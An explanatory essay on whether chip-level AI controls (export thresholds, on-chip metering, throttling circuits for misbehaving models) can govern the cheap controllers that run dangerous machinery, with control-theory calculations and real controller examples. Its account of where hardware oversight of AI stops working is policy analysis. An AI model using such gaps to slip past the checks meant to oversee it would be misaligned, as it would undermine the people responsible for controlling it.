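# How little computing is needed to command dangerous physical equipment

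## What do chip-level controls on AI cover?

Chip-level enforcement uses hardware to enforce rules about AI, by limiting either who can get certain chips or what those chips will run. The governments and researchers who favour it focus on accelerators, which are high-performance chips built to train and run large AI models. But equipment that can injure people directly, such as presses, pumps, furnaces, cranes and substation breakers, usually runs on a small industrial computer, a chip that costs a few dollars, or a handful of relays with no chip at all. This difference limits what rules about accelerators can achieve, to an extent that depends on which part of a dangerous act, if any, involves heavy computing.

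### From a decision to a moving part

The controls of an electric garage door have the same basic parts as those of more dangerous equipment. Someone decides to close the door and presses a button. A small circuit board in the ceiling unit registers the press, checks a couple of switches and sends a weak electrical signal. That signal closes a relay, which connects the motor to the mains, and the motor pulls the door down.

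The motor is the actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action. Valves, heaters and circuit breakers are actuators too. The board is the controller, which produces the signal that the actuator follows. A controller need not be electronic, so a clockwork timer would count. The relay is the power stage, which turns a weak control signal into the current an actuator needs. Electronics can do this too. The decision comes before all of these steps, and a person, a timer or software can make it.

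The power stage is the reason a machine's force is a poor guide to the size of its computer. An output pin on a typical small chip can deliver a few hundredths of an ampere at five volts, or about a fifth of a watt. A half-horsepower door motor draws several amperes from the mains. The relay lets the chip's small signal switch this much larger current. If an engineer swaps in a bigger motor and a heavier relay, the program on the board can stay the same.

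While the door moves, the board keeps checking whether the door has reached the floor or something has broken the light beam across the opening. It stops the motor in the first case and reverses it in the second. This is a simple control loop, which repeatedly measures a state, compares it with a target and corrects it. A thermostat does the same with temperature.

The chip on the board is normally a microcontroller, a cheap chip with a small processor, memory, and input and output pins. Factories and waterworks more often use a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a short program and sets its outputs. Owners keep such equipment for a long time. A restriction on the sale of new chips does not remove any of the installed base, which is the equipment and controllers already in use.

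An AI model would mostly be involved in the decision. A model in a data centre might work out that the door should close, or might write the program that the board runs, but its output moves nothing until a controller and a power stage pass it on. The relay closes the same way whether the decision came from a model or from a person with the remote.

### Why the controls settled on accelerators

"Compute governance" is the usual name for steering AI through the supply and use of computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A government can hardly keep data, algorithms and trained models from spreading, because anyone can copy them, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make the computing behind advanced AI a good place to intervene, and each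 applies quite differently to the chip in a garage door.

They call it detectable because large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which draw a great deal of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A microcontroller runs on tens of milliwatts, too little for an inspector to find it from its electricity use.

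The second property on the list is excludability, meaning that a seller can withhold a physical chip from a buyer. In principle this is true of any object, but the seller has to know who the buyer is. Manufacturers ship tens of billions of microcontrollers a year, through distributors and hobby shops and inside toys and toasters. The third property is quantifiability, meaning that officials can measure, report and verify computing power. They could do this for microcontrollers too, but the result would be useless, because a chip's operations per second don't show whether its output pin is connected to a doorbell or a furnace.

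A few firms dominate the AI chip supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Many companies in many countries make microcontrollers on older production lines that don't need these machines.

Sastry and colleagues deliberately focused on accelerators. They use "AI chips" to mean data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI work, and the first guardrail they recommend against overreach is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from governance. Their worries include threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial information and the concentration of power, all of which grow if officials start tracking everyone's electronics.

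They also concede that small-scale uses of computing that pose major risks, such as specialised AI for military purposes, will probably need other approaches. Their list of limitations includes narrow models that take little computing yet have dangerous capabilities. But this concession is about small AI models, and compute governance as they describe it was never meant to cover a controller with no AI in it.

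### An 8-bit chip on the export-control scale

US export law puts a number on "high-performance". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed, weighted by the bit length of its operations. The definition stands in a technical note to export category 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips on the US control list:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, the step that neural networks repeat most. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the one that gives the highest result.

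A chip falls in the top tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers some less dense chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall in neither tier unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so that is the relevant threshold for anything resembling a machine controller.

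Nvidia's H200, a data-centre accelerator, peaks at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.

At the other end is the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller familiar to hobbyists from the Arduino Uno board, where it runs at 16 MHz. Its datasheet lists two clock cycles for multiplying two 8-bit numbers. The product is 16 bits long, so adding it to a running total takes two 8-bit additions at one cycle each. That makes four cycles in all:

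- 16,000,000 cycles per second ÷ 4 = 4,000,000 multiply-accumulates per second, or 0.000004 MacTOPS
- TPP = 2 × 0.000004 × 8 = 0.000064
- 4,800 ÷ 0.000064 = 75,000,000

The microcontroller falls short of the threshold by a factor of 75 million. This estimate overstates the chip's speed, because the four-cycle figure excludes the time needed to fetch the numbers from memory. At its full rated speed of 20 MHz, the chip would still fall short by a factor of 60 million.

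The factor of 75 million compares how fast the two chips do the arithmetic of neural networks, and a garage-door program may not contain a single multiplication. TPP is a sensible measure of how quickly a chip could train or run a large model, but it doesn't measure what the chip can switch on. The ratio therefore shows how far a regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover such a controller, not whether the controller can do damage. A threshold that low would also cover every phone, laptop and games console.

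### What US law restricts in December 2026

The thresholds trigger a licence requirement, not a ban. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, has reviewed some licence applications for China and Macau case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the bureau names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It still presumes it will refuse applications for faster chips.

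An exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen its customers so that nobody on a prohibited list rents the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users located or headquartered in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

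Nearly all of this concerns the chip, its owner and whoever logs in to it. Use is considered only when the exporter certifies that the sale does not breach existing controls on end users and end uses, and even then the controlled item is the accelerator. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for a licensing office to read. Governments have also restricted ordinary chips, notably those bound for Russia, but they did so to deprive a war economy of parts, not to govern AI.

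Congress may soon add to these rules with the Chip Security Act, which deals with accelerators after they have left the country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad, so that someone can reliably verify whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a buyer could move incriminating chips before an audit that it knows is coming, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice. The quoted definition at least partly supports this objection, because it describes the audits as "periodic"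 and does not require them to be unannounced.

The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That same month, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described plans to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the Senate's version.

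On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text, so none of this was law. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes one advocate of AI safeguards who puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65%.

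Smuggling is the reason for the tracking provisions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Tracking seems feasible. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a House backer of the act, that its chips could be tracked, although the industry opposed the bill. Faisal writes that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits.

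Keeping accelerators from some buyers takes all this effort even though they are expensive, bulky once assembled into servers, and sold by a handful of firms. Nobody should expect the same approach to work for a part that fits under a fingernail.

### What a chip could enforce by itself

Export rules govern where a chip may go. Other proposals would build controls into the hardware, so that the chip reports on its own use or blocks certain work. Ansari sorts 20 such mechanisms by purpose. Monitoring reveals what people are using computing power for, verification proves that a claim of compliance is true, and enforcement constrains or penalises a breach.

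Several of the monitoring mechanisms need no new chips. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what network links, for billing. Software classifiers that use power draw, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody was trying to hide the training in those settings, and Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise.

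On-chip metering goes deeper. The chip itself would count its operations and stop, or demand a new licence, when it has used up an allowance. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each able to switch off some essential logic. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy less than 1% of an Nvidia H100 with its 80 billion. The weakness is exposure, as no single tamper-proof casing protects them.
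- One separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, which watches every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. Engineers can harden this more easily, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
- The performance counters that the H100 already contains. This is the cheapest option and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against an adversary, because engineers built those counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

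None of the three mechanisms is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most, such as metering and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature.

A newer proposal is meant for cases where the model itself is the danger. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that existing proposals (usage reports, firmware licences, isolated processing areas, taps on the links between chips, a kill switch) mostly work as on-off controls and mostly assume the threat is a person who should not have the chip. They propose circuits that would slow the chip by degrees by restricting its memory system, for example by shrinking the L2 cache,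 a pool of fast memory that all the chip's cores share. In a simulated Nvidia A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%. The mechanism would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells. Something else would have to trigger it, because the paper leaves open how to detect a misbehaving model. All the evidence comes from simulations of a chip design that is no longer new.

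Ma and Forzani argue that a throttled model must either work more slowly, which leaves more time for an investigation, or be replaced by a weaker model. Both effects occur where decisions are made, so slowing the accelerator does nothing to a motor once the model has sent its command or written the program that a microcontroller now runs. Metering, licences and kill switches have the same limit, because they act while the accelerator is computing, and a controller can go on following a finished program for years. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts use secure hardware that permits an action only after checking a proof that it meets a formal rule. Unusually, this hardware could be installed on the dangerous equipment itself.

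### The mismatch argument

From facts like these a sceptic can build an argument against relying on chips for safety. It runs as follows.

1. Chip-level enforcement applies to accelerators: chips above a performance threshold, or chips with a special mechanism built in.
2. A controller can command a dangerous actuator with far less computing than an accelerator provides.
3. Therefore chip-level enforcement does not govern the controllers of dangerous actuators.
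4. Anyone who can command a dangerous actuator can cause serious physical harm without needing an accelerator at any stage.
5. Therefore chip-level enforcement cannot prevent physical harm.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the weak form of the argument, that accelerator rules do not govern actuators, which is hard to dispute. The thresholds in 3A090 establish the first premise for current US export law, and Sastry and colleagues support the exclusion on principle. The second premise is an empirical claim. It is true of a garage door and surely of many other machines, though perhaps not of one that must navigate a crowd on its own. A government could in theory make the first premise false by extending its rules to every chip. Given the factor of 75 million, that would mean licensing practically all electronics, and the rules would still not cover relays and clockwork.

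The strong form adds steps 4 and 5, but a rule can prevent a dangerous act without controlling everything the act requires. Governments control enriched uranium but not copper wire, although a bomb needs both. The controls are still useful because enriched uranium is necessary and hard to get. (Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix.) Chip controls could likewise prevent a dangerous act if some stage of it needs an accelerator and the culprit could not complete that stage any other way.

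A plant operator with a grudge, a key to the control room and twenty years' experience needs no help from a large model, so limits on who can run one would not prevent that attack. An outsider first has to learn which valve matters, how the plant's safety systems will respond when it moves, and how to get a command to the controller. If the outsider could get that knowledge only from a large model, then the harm did depend on accelerators, however simple the chip that controls the valve, and limits on who can run such a model could have prevented it.

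Sastry and colleagues note that algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and the same is true of whatever a model produces. Once a plan or a short program exists, nobody needs an accelerator to store, copy or follow it, so a rule on accelerators has to work before the model delivers its answer.

The word "prevent" in step 5 is also ambiguous. If it means preventing every physical harm, the conclusion is true but trivial, since people can hurt each other with hammers. If it means preventing any physical harm, a single harm that depended on a large model would refute the conclusion. The question worth arguing about is what share of serious physical harms has a stage that only an accelerator can carry out, and whether that share is growing as models improve or shrinking as the same abilities come to fit on smaller chips.

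## How much information and computing does a control loop need?

The mismatch argument's second premise was that a controller can command a dangerous actuator with far less computing than an accelerator provides. For many machines, counting the controller's operations is enough to check this premise. The total depends mostly on whether the controller has to monitor the results of its commands.

### Commands without feedback

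An open-loop controller sends commands without checking their effects. Switching a pump on takes one bit and no arithmetic. A timed sequence takes slightly more. For example, traffic lights on a fixed cycle follow a list of times and lamp settings. If the program adds one to a counter ten times a second and compares each result with the next time on the list, it performs 20 operations a second.

Many accidents can happen without accurate control, so open-loop control, which does not measure its results, can be enough to cause them. A mechanical press comes down just as hard whether or not a sensor measures the position of its ram. *AVR221* (2006), the chipmaker Atmel's guide to programming feedback on its 8-bit microcontrollers, calls open-loop control unsatisfactory in many cases and often impossible. That is fair for a product that has to work well, since a conveyor that runs for a fixed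 time will stop short under a heavy load.

### Feedback in eight operations

On-off control is the crudest kind of feedback. A thermostat might switch the heating on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C. This takes two comparisons per reading and leaves the temperature swinging between those limits. Analog Devices' *Mixed-Signal Control Circuits Use Microcontroller for Flexibility in Implementing PID Algorithms* contrasts on-off control with a controller that holds a narrower range by continuously adjusting the speed of a cooling fan.

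The usual way to calculate such adjustments is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which Atmel calls the "industry standard":

u(n) = Kp × e(n) + Ki × [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(n)] + Kd × [e(n) − e(n−1)]

Here e(n) is the error at update n (the target minus the measurement), and u(n) is the command to the power stage. Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer chooses to suit the machine.

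For example, an oven with a target of 200°C might read 190°C now, up from 188°C at the last update, so the error has fallen from 12 to 10. In this example, the errors so far add up to 60 and the constants are 2, 0.1 and 5.

- The proportional term is 2 × 10 = 20. It responds to the present error, but it can't hold the oven at 200°C by itself, because at zero error it would turn the heater off.
- The integral term is 0.1 × 60 = 6. It keeps building up for as long as the oven is too cold, so it ends up supplying the heat that the proportional term can't.
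- The derivative term is 5 × (10 − 12) = −10. It eases off the heat because the oven is already closing in on the target.

The command is 20 + 6 − 10 = 16, which might mean 16% of full heater power. Calculating it took eight operations: a subtraction to find the error, an addition to update the running sum, a subtraction to find the change, three multiplications and two final additions. A rearranged formula needs slightly fewer. The program in Microchip's *dsPIC® DSC Implementation of a PID Loop* adds three products to its previous command, so each update needs one subtraction and three multiply-accumulates. This takes 13 cycles, or about a third of a millionth of a second, on a chip that runs 40 million instructions a second.

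A thousand updates a second is far more than an oven needs and fast even for a motor. With eight operations per update, a controller running at that rate does 8,000 operations a second. Nvidia rates its Rubin accelerator, now in full production, at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, 500 billion times as many.

Real programs have overheads, and Atmel's routine takes 877 processor cycles per update, partly because an 8-bit chip must handle larger numbers in pieces. At 16 MHz, a thousand updates a second would keep the ATmega328P busy for only 5.5% of the time, though an engineer would first have to rescale the routine's constants, which suit updates about once a second. The routine fits in 534 bytes of program memory. The earlier factor of 75 million compared this chip's top speed with a legal threshold. The new figure is much larger because it compares a job that leaves the chip mostly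 idle with a leading accelerator at full speed.

Choosing the constants is harder than applying the formula, but engineers do it before the machine starts operating. In a classic method described by Atmel, they turn off the integral and derivative terms, raise Kp until the machine oscillates steadily, and use that gain and the period of the oscillation to look up all three constants in a table. This takes access to the machine and some knowledge of it, but hardly any computing. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) says more generally that working out a controller's settings in advance may take sophisticated and intensive computation, while the loop that then runs is "simple, fast, and rigid". If a large model helps with a loop like this, it probably helps at the design stage.

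### One bit per doubling

PID controls many machines with very little computing, but that doesn't establish what the minimum is or whether some machines need much more. Control theorists have found an exact minimum for the information a control loop needs, but not for the arithmetic.

A system is unstable if small deviations grow by themselves. A balanced stick is unstable because it falls faster the further it leans, while an oven left alone cools down and stays cool. If an unstable system is also linear (doubling the deviation or the push doubles its effect), a deviation left alone is multiplied by the same factor, called the gain, a, in every time step.

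According to the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise such a system only if it receives more than log₂ a bits per step. This means that it needs at least one bit in the time a deviation takes to double. If a system has several independent deviations, the threshold is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all the gains above 1. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) traces the earliest versions of the theorem to work by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul.

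To see why, suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval 1 cm wide. With a gain of 3, the interval is 3 cm wide one step later. The controller can shift the whole interval by pushing the system left or right, but only information from the sensor can narrow it. With M possible messages, the sensor can at best report which of M equal pieces of the interval contains the deviation. Each step therefore multiplies the width by 3/M, so the width grows without limit unless M is at least 3.

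*Control Capacity* (2017) describes the same process differently, with the deviation written in binary as a vertical stack of bits, the most significant at the top. Each step pushes the stack upward, and bits that were lost in the noise appear at the bottom. To keep the stack from growing, the controller has to cancel log₂ a bits per step, and it needs the value of each bit it cancels.

In practice, the number of distinct messages a sensor can choose from must be a whole number. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the minimum needed to stabilize the system is floor(a) + 1 possible messages per step, where floor(a) is the gain rounded down. For a gain below 1, the formula gives one possible message, which carries no information, and the system needs none because it settles by itself. For a gain of at least 1 but less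 than 2, it gives two possible messages, or one bit per step.

Earlier researchers had established this count for noise of limited size. For bell-curve noise, which has no limit, the best earlier result required one more message. The extra message mattered because, as Kostina and colleagues note, many real systems have gains between 1 and 2, and nobody knew whether a single bit was enough to control them.

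In their scheme for limited noise, the sensor and controller both have the bounds −C and C on the deviation X, and noise adds at most B in either direction at each step.

1. The sensor sends one bit, which tells the controller whether X is positive or negative.
2. If X is positive, growth alone will carry it to somewhere between 0 and aC. The controller pushes back by aC/2, half that range. If X is negative, it pushes equally hard the other way.
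3. X now lies between −aC/2 and aC/2, give or take the noise. Both sides replace C with (a/2)C + B and start again.

If a is below 2, a/2 is below 1 and C shrinks until it settles at B/(1 − a/2). With a gain of 1.5 and B equal to 1, a C of 10 falls to 8.5, then to about 7.4 and 6.5, and eventually to 4. After that the controller always pushes with the same force and changes only the direction, so a two-way switch like a thermostat's could replace it.

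No cleverer scheme can manage with fewer messages. Imagine that the controller even knows all the noise in advance, so that its only uncertainty is where X started. After n steps with M possible messages each, it can have received at most Mⁿ different sequences, and so has at most Mⁿ overall corrections to choose from. Any one correction rescues only a narrow band of starting points, because growth has stretched every gap between them by a factor of aⁿ. If M is less than a, the combined width of all these bands shrinks towards zero. (Gains that are exact whole numbers need a separate proof.)

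If the noise has no upper limit, a rare, very large gust can push X outside the range that the sensor and controller both assume. Kostina and colleagues therefore occasionally use the one bit to report whether X is still in range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and multiplies the range by a large factor at each step until the sensor reports that the range contains X again.

### Balancing a pendulum

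An upside-down pendulum is the textbook example of an unstable machine. For a weight on top of a light rod of length L metres, a small tilt grows at a rate of √(9.81/L) per second. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) gives the general formula for a stick on a moving hand, which reduces to this one when the stick is light. An ordinary stick, with its weight spread evenly, behaves like a light rod two-thirds as long with a weight on top.

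| | 1 m | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 3.13 per second | 9.90 per second |
| Time for a tilt to double | 0.22 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Minimum information (growth rate ÷ ln 2) | 4.5 bits per second | 14.3 bits per second |
| Gain at ten samples a second | e^0.313 ≈ 1.37 | e^0.990 ≈ 2.69 |
| Messages needed per sample | 2 (one bit) | 3 |

At ten samples a second, one bit per sample is enough for the 1 m pendulum but not for the 10 cm one, because the shorter pendulum's tilt more than doubles between samples. At 20 samples a second, its tilt grows by a factor of only 1.64 between samples, so one bit is enough. Anyone with a telescopic pointer can confirm that a shorter pendulum is harder to balance.

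In *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019), Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti balanced a real pendulum, an 18 cm sheet of plywood with two small propellers to push it upright. Its growth rate was 7.32 per second, so the theorem's minimum was 10.56 bits per second, but they used only 8.66. The theorem still holds, because the 8.66 counts only the contents of the messages. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the timing also carried information. The loop ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer far more powerful than the arithmetic required.

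These figures all describe what it takes to keep a pendulum upright. Letting it fall requires no information, and neither does letting any other machine fail if it stays safe only because its controller keeps working.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem sets a minimum for the number of bits received, not for the arithmetic needed to produce them. One bit could come from a glance at a dial or from a week of calculation. For the pendulum, the quantity that grows is the tilt plus the ratio of tilting speed to growth rate, so the sensor needs only one multiplication, one addition and a check of the sign to produce the bit.

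Staying upright is also a low standard. A stable pendulum may still wobble a great deal, and Matni and colleagues have an exact formula for the worst wobble. If a disturbance can add at most 1 unit per step, and the controller's response takes effect T steps after the disturbance does, the largest deviation under the best possible controller with R bits per step is

1 + a + … + a^(T−1) + a^T ÷ (2^R − a)

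For the 1 m pendulum at ten samples a second, with a response one step late, one bit per sample keeps the deviation within 3.2 units. Two bits reduce this limit to 1.5 units and three bits to 1.2. Eight bits bring it within 1% of the minimum possible, which is 1 unit, the size of the disturbance that has just arrived. An 8-bit chip handles eight bits as a single number, so the added precision requires almost no extra computing. *Interplay Between Transmission Delay, Average Data Rate, and Performance* (2017) reports a similar result for a system with a gain of 2, where about three bits came fairly close to the performance of an unrestricted link.

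Delay does more damage. Kostina and colleagues proved that a constant delay doesn't change the number of messages needed for stability, but it makes the wobble worse. If the response comes three steps late instead of one, the formula gives a wobble of 8.3 units with one bit and 4.2 with unlimited bits. Better data can partly make up for delay. In the plywood experiment, messages grew from one bit to seven when the longest possible delay rose from 6 to 15 thousandths of a second. But Leong and Doyle show that with a delay of τ seconds, any controller amplifies the worst measurement noise by at least e^(growth rate × τ). At 0.3 seconds, a typical human delay, the minimum amplification is a factor of 2.6 for the 1 m pendulum and about 20 for the 10 cm one.

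A control loop needs a prompt answer more than it needs a lot of arithmetic. The ATmega328P runs Atmel's routine in 55 millionths of a second, and this delay raises the noise limit by less than a tenth of a percent for either pendulum, so a faster chip would improve almost nothing. A large model that took a full second to reply would amplify noise at least 23-fold on the 1 m pendulum and 20,000-fold on the 10 cm one.

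The theorem also assumes that the controller knows the gain exactly. In *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, Okano and Ishii (2018) derived the minimum data rate for a broad class of controllers that know the gain only to within a range. If the gain is 3, give or take 0.35, their formula gives a minimum of 1.88 bits per sample. That is 0.14 bits more than the 1.74 a controller would need if it knew the gain to be exactly 3.35, the worst case.

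A strongly nonlinear system can need more information or computing to control. A pendulum's tilt grows by a constant factor only while it is small, and Khojasteh and colleagues kept theirs within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Atmel cautions that PID may work only close to one operating state. Kawan and Yüksel write that linear approximations work well for holding a system near a point but hardly at all for stabilising it from an arbitrary starting state. One remedy is to store several sets of PID constants and switch between them as the machine moves through its range, which adds little more than a table lookup.

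Model predictive control is a remedy that needs more computing. At every update, it simulates the near future and searches for the best series of commands. For a machine with 12 state variables and four motors, a controller might look 20 steps ahead and update 100 times a second. By a rough count, a standard solver that makes ten passes per update would then need a few hundred million operations a second, which is tens of thousands of times as much as a PID loop needs and about a ten-millionth of what one Rubin accelerator can do.

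Control loops that use cameras need still more computing. A sensor on the pendulum's axle delivers the tilt as a number. A camera with 640 × 480 pixels and 30 frames a second delivers 9.2 million pixels a second, and passing a simple 3 × 3 filter over them takes about 170 million operations a second, before any program has found the pendulum in the picture. Neural networks need more than that. MobileNetV2, which Google researchers designed for phones, uses about 300 million multiply-accumulates to classify one small image, or 18 billion operations a second at 30 images a second. Naming an object is a different task from measuring a tilt, so this figure shows only the rough scale. More than two million PID loops could run on the same amount of computing, and a Rubin accelerator could do over 200,000 times as much.

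Engineers usually keep such work out of the fast loop. In Matni and colleagues' example of an aircraft, a guidance program plans the route and issues new commands comparatively rarely, while a simple control law corrects the aircraft's motion at a high rate. The fast loop needs only a target to follow, so the planning can run more slowly on a different computer.

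## What computers run dangerous machines in practice?

Chips that cost a few dollars have guided cutting tools and flown model aircraft for years, as the operation counts for control loops suggest they can. The table gives figures from manuals, datasheets and project documentation for five controllers, with Nvidia's H200 accelerator in the last row for comparison.

| Controller | Processor | Clock speed | Memory | Loop or scan time |
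|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine (Grbl) | ATmega328P, 8-bit | 16 MHz | 32 KB program, 2 KB working | 0.033 ms between motor pulses at top speed |
| 3D printer (Marlin) | ATmega2560, 8-bit | 16 MHz | 256 KB program, 8 KB working | About 160 ms between heater updates |
| Model aircraft (ArduPilot Mega) | ATmega2560, 8-bit | 16 MHz | 256 KB program, 8 KB working | 10 ms for a multicopter, 20 ms for an aeroplane |
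| Small PLC (MicroLogix 1400) | Rockwell specifies program time instead | – | 10K words program, 10K words data | 0.7 ms for a typical 1K-word program |
| Apollo Guidance Computer | Built from simple logic gates, 16-bit words | 2.048 MHz | 36K words fixed, 2K words erasable | 100 ms for the lunar module's autopilot, 2 s for landing guidance |
| Nvidia H200 | Accelerator | About 2 GHz | 141 GB | No control loop of its own |

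The H200 accelerator's lead over the milling machine's chip is smallest in clock speed, which is only about 120 times as high. Its TPP is about 250 million times as high because it does far more calculations per clock cycle.

Grbl is free software for milling machines, which cut wood or metal with a spinning tool. A program on a desktop computer turns a drawing into a list of moves. Grbl reads the list, plans speeds up to 18 moves ahead so that the tool can round corners smoothly, and sends pulses to motors that turn one small step per pulse. Grbl's project page gives a maximum of 30,000 pulses a second, which leaves the chip it runs on 533 clock cycles for each. At that rate, the tool on a machine with 250 steps to the millimetre would move 120 mm a second. Grbl normally doesn't measure the tool's position, so if a clamp blocks the tool and the motor stalls, the program keeps sending pulses.

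Marlin, the 3D-printer firmware, runs on the ATmega2560, a larger relative of the same chip. The project's introduction lists Průša Research, Creality and Ultimaker among the companies that ship a variant. The firmware can also drive laser engravers. It takes up about 50 to 100 kB, according to the hobbyist printer project RepRap, which leaves more than half of the chip's program memory empty. A printer's nozzle usually runs at around 200°C or more, and a heater that stays on can start a fire, but Marlin recalculates the heater's power only about six times a second.

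The early ArduPilot boards used this chip to fly aircraft. SparkFun, which sold one, says its autopilot handled both stabilisation and navigation. Boxtec's *ArduPilot Mega Arduino UAV Controller* adds that only memory limited the number of waypoints. The board also had an ATmega328 in a separate failsafe circuit, which could switch control between the autopilot and a person with a radio transmitter.

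The Apollo Guidance Computer had less computing power than any of these hobby boards. *A computer built from NOR gates* (2019) compares the machine's power to an early microprocessor's and notes that its arithmetic unit could only add. Its strengths were its compact size and its many connections to the spacecraft. Infoage Science/History Learning Center's *The Apollo Guidance Computer* (2013) says it had to navigate to the Moon, control the spacecraft's attitude through a digital autopilot, and handle the lunar landing, ascent and rendezvous. One addition took about 20 millionths of a second. The ATmega328P adds two 16-bit numbers about 160 times as fast, though it has less than half as much memory. This comparison slightly understates the computing Apollo needed, because mainframes in Houston did much of the trajectory work and radioed the results up. But the onboard computer fired the thrusters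 and throttled the engine during the descent.

### One cycle of a PLC

A PLC comes in a rugged case with screw terminals for wires, unlike a bare hobby board. Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix 1400 Controllers* lists typical uses of that model, including packaging, water and wastewater, conveyors, and clutch and brake control.

A PLC in a waterworks might use its cycle to decide whether a pump should fill a water tower:

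1. It reads the inputs. The PLC copies the state of every switch and sensor into a table in its memory. The table might now show that the water is low, the stop button is out and the motor is cool.
2. It runs the program from top to bottom. One rule might be "if the water is low and the stop button is out and the motor is cool, turn the pump on". The program works from the table, so a switch that changes halfway through can't give two rules different answers. It writes "pump on" in a second table.
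3. It sets the outputs. The PLC copies the second table to its output terminals. One terminal closes a relay, and the pump starts.
4. It deals with messages and checks itself. The PLC answers any displays or other computers on its network, then resets a countdown called a watchdog. If a cycle ever takes longer than the countdown allows, the PLC stops the program and normally switches its outputs off. This is the right response for a press but possibly the wrong one for a cooling pump.

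A programmable controller runs its rules in a repeating cycle, and most of them are yes-or-no logic. Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix 1400 Programmable Controllers Instruction Set Reference Manual* groups the basic ones as "relay-type" instructions, with names such as "Examine if Closed" and "Output Energize". It also lists instructions for timers, counters, comparisons and PID control.

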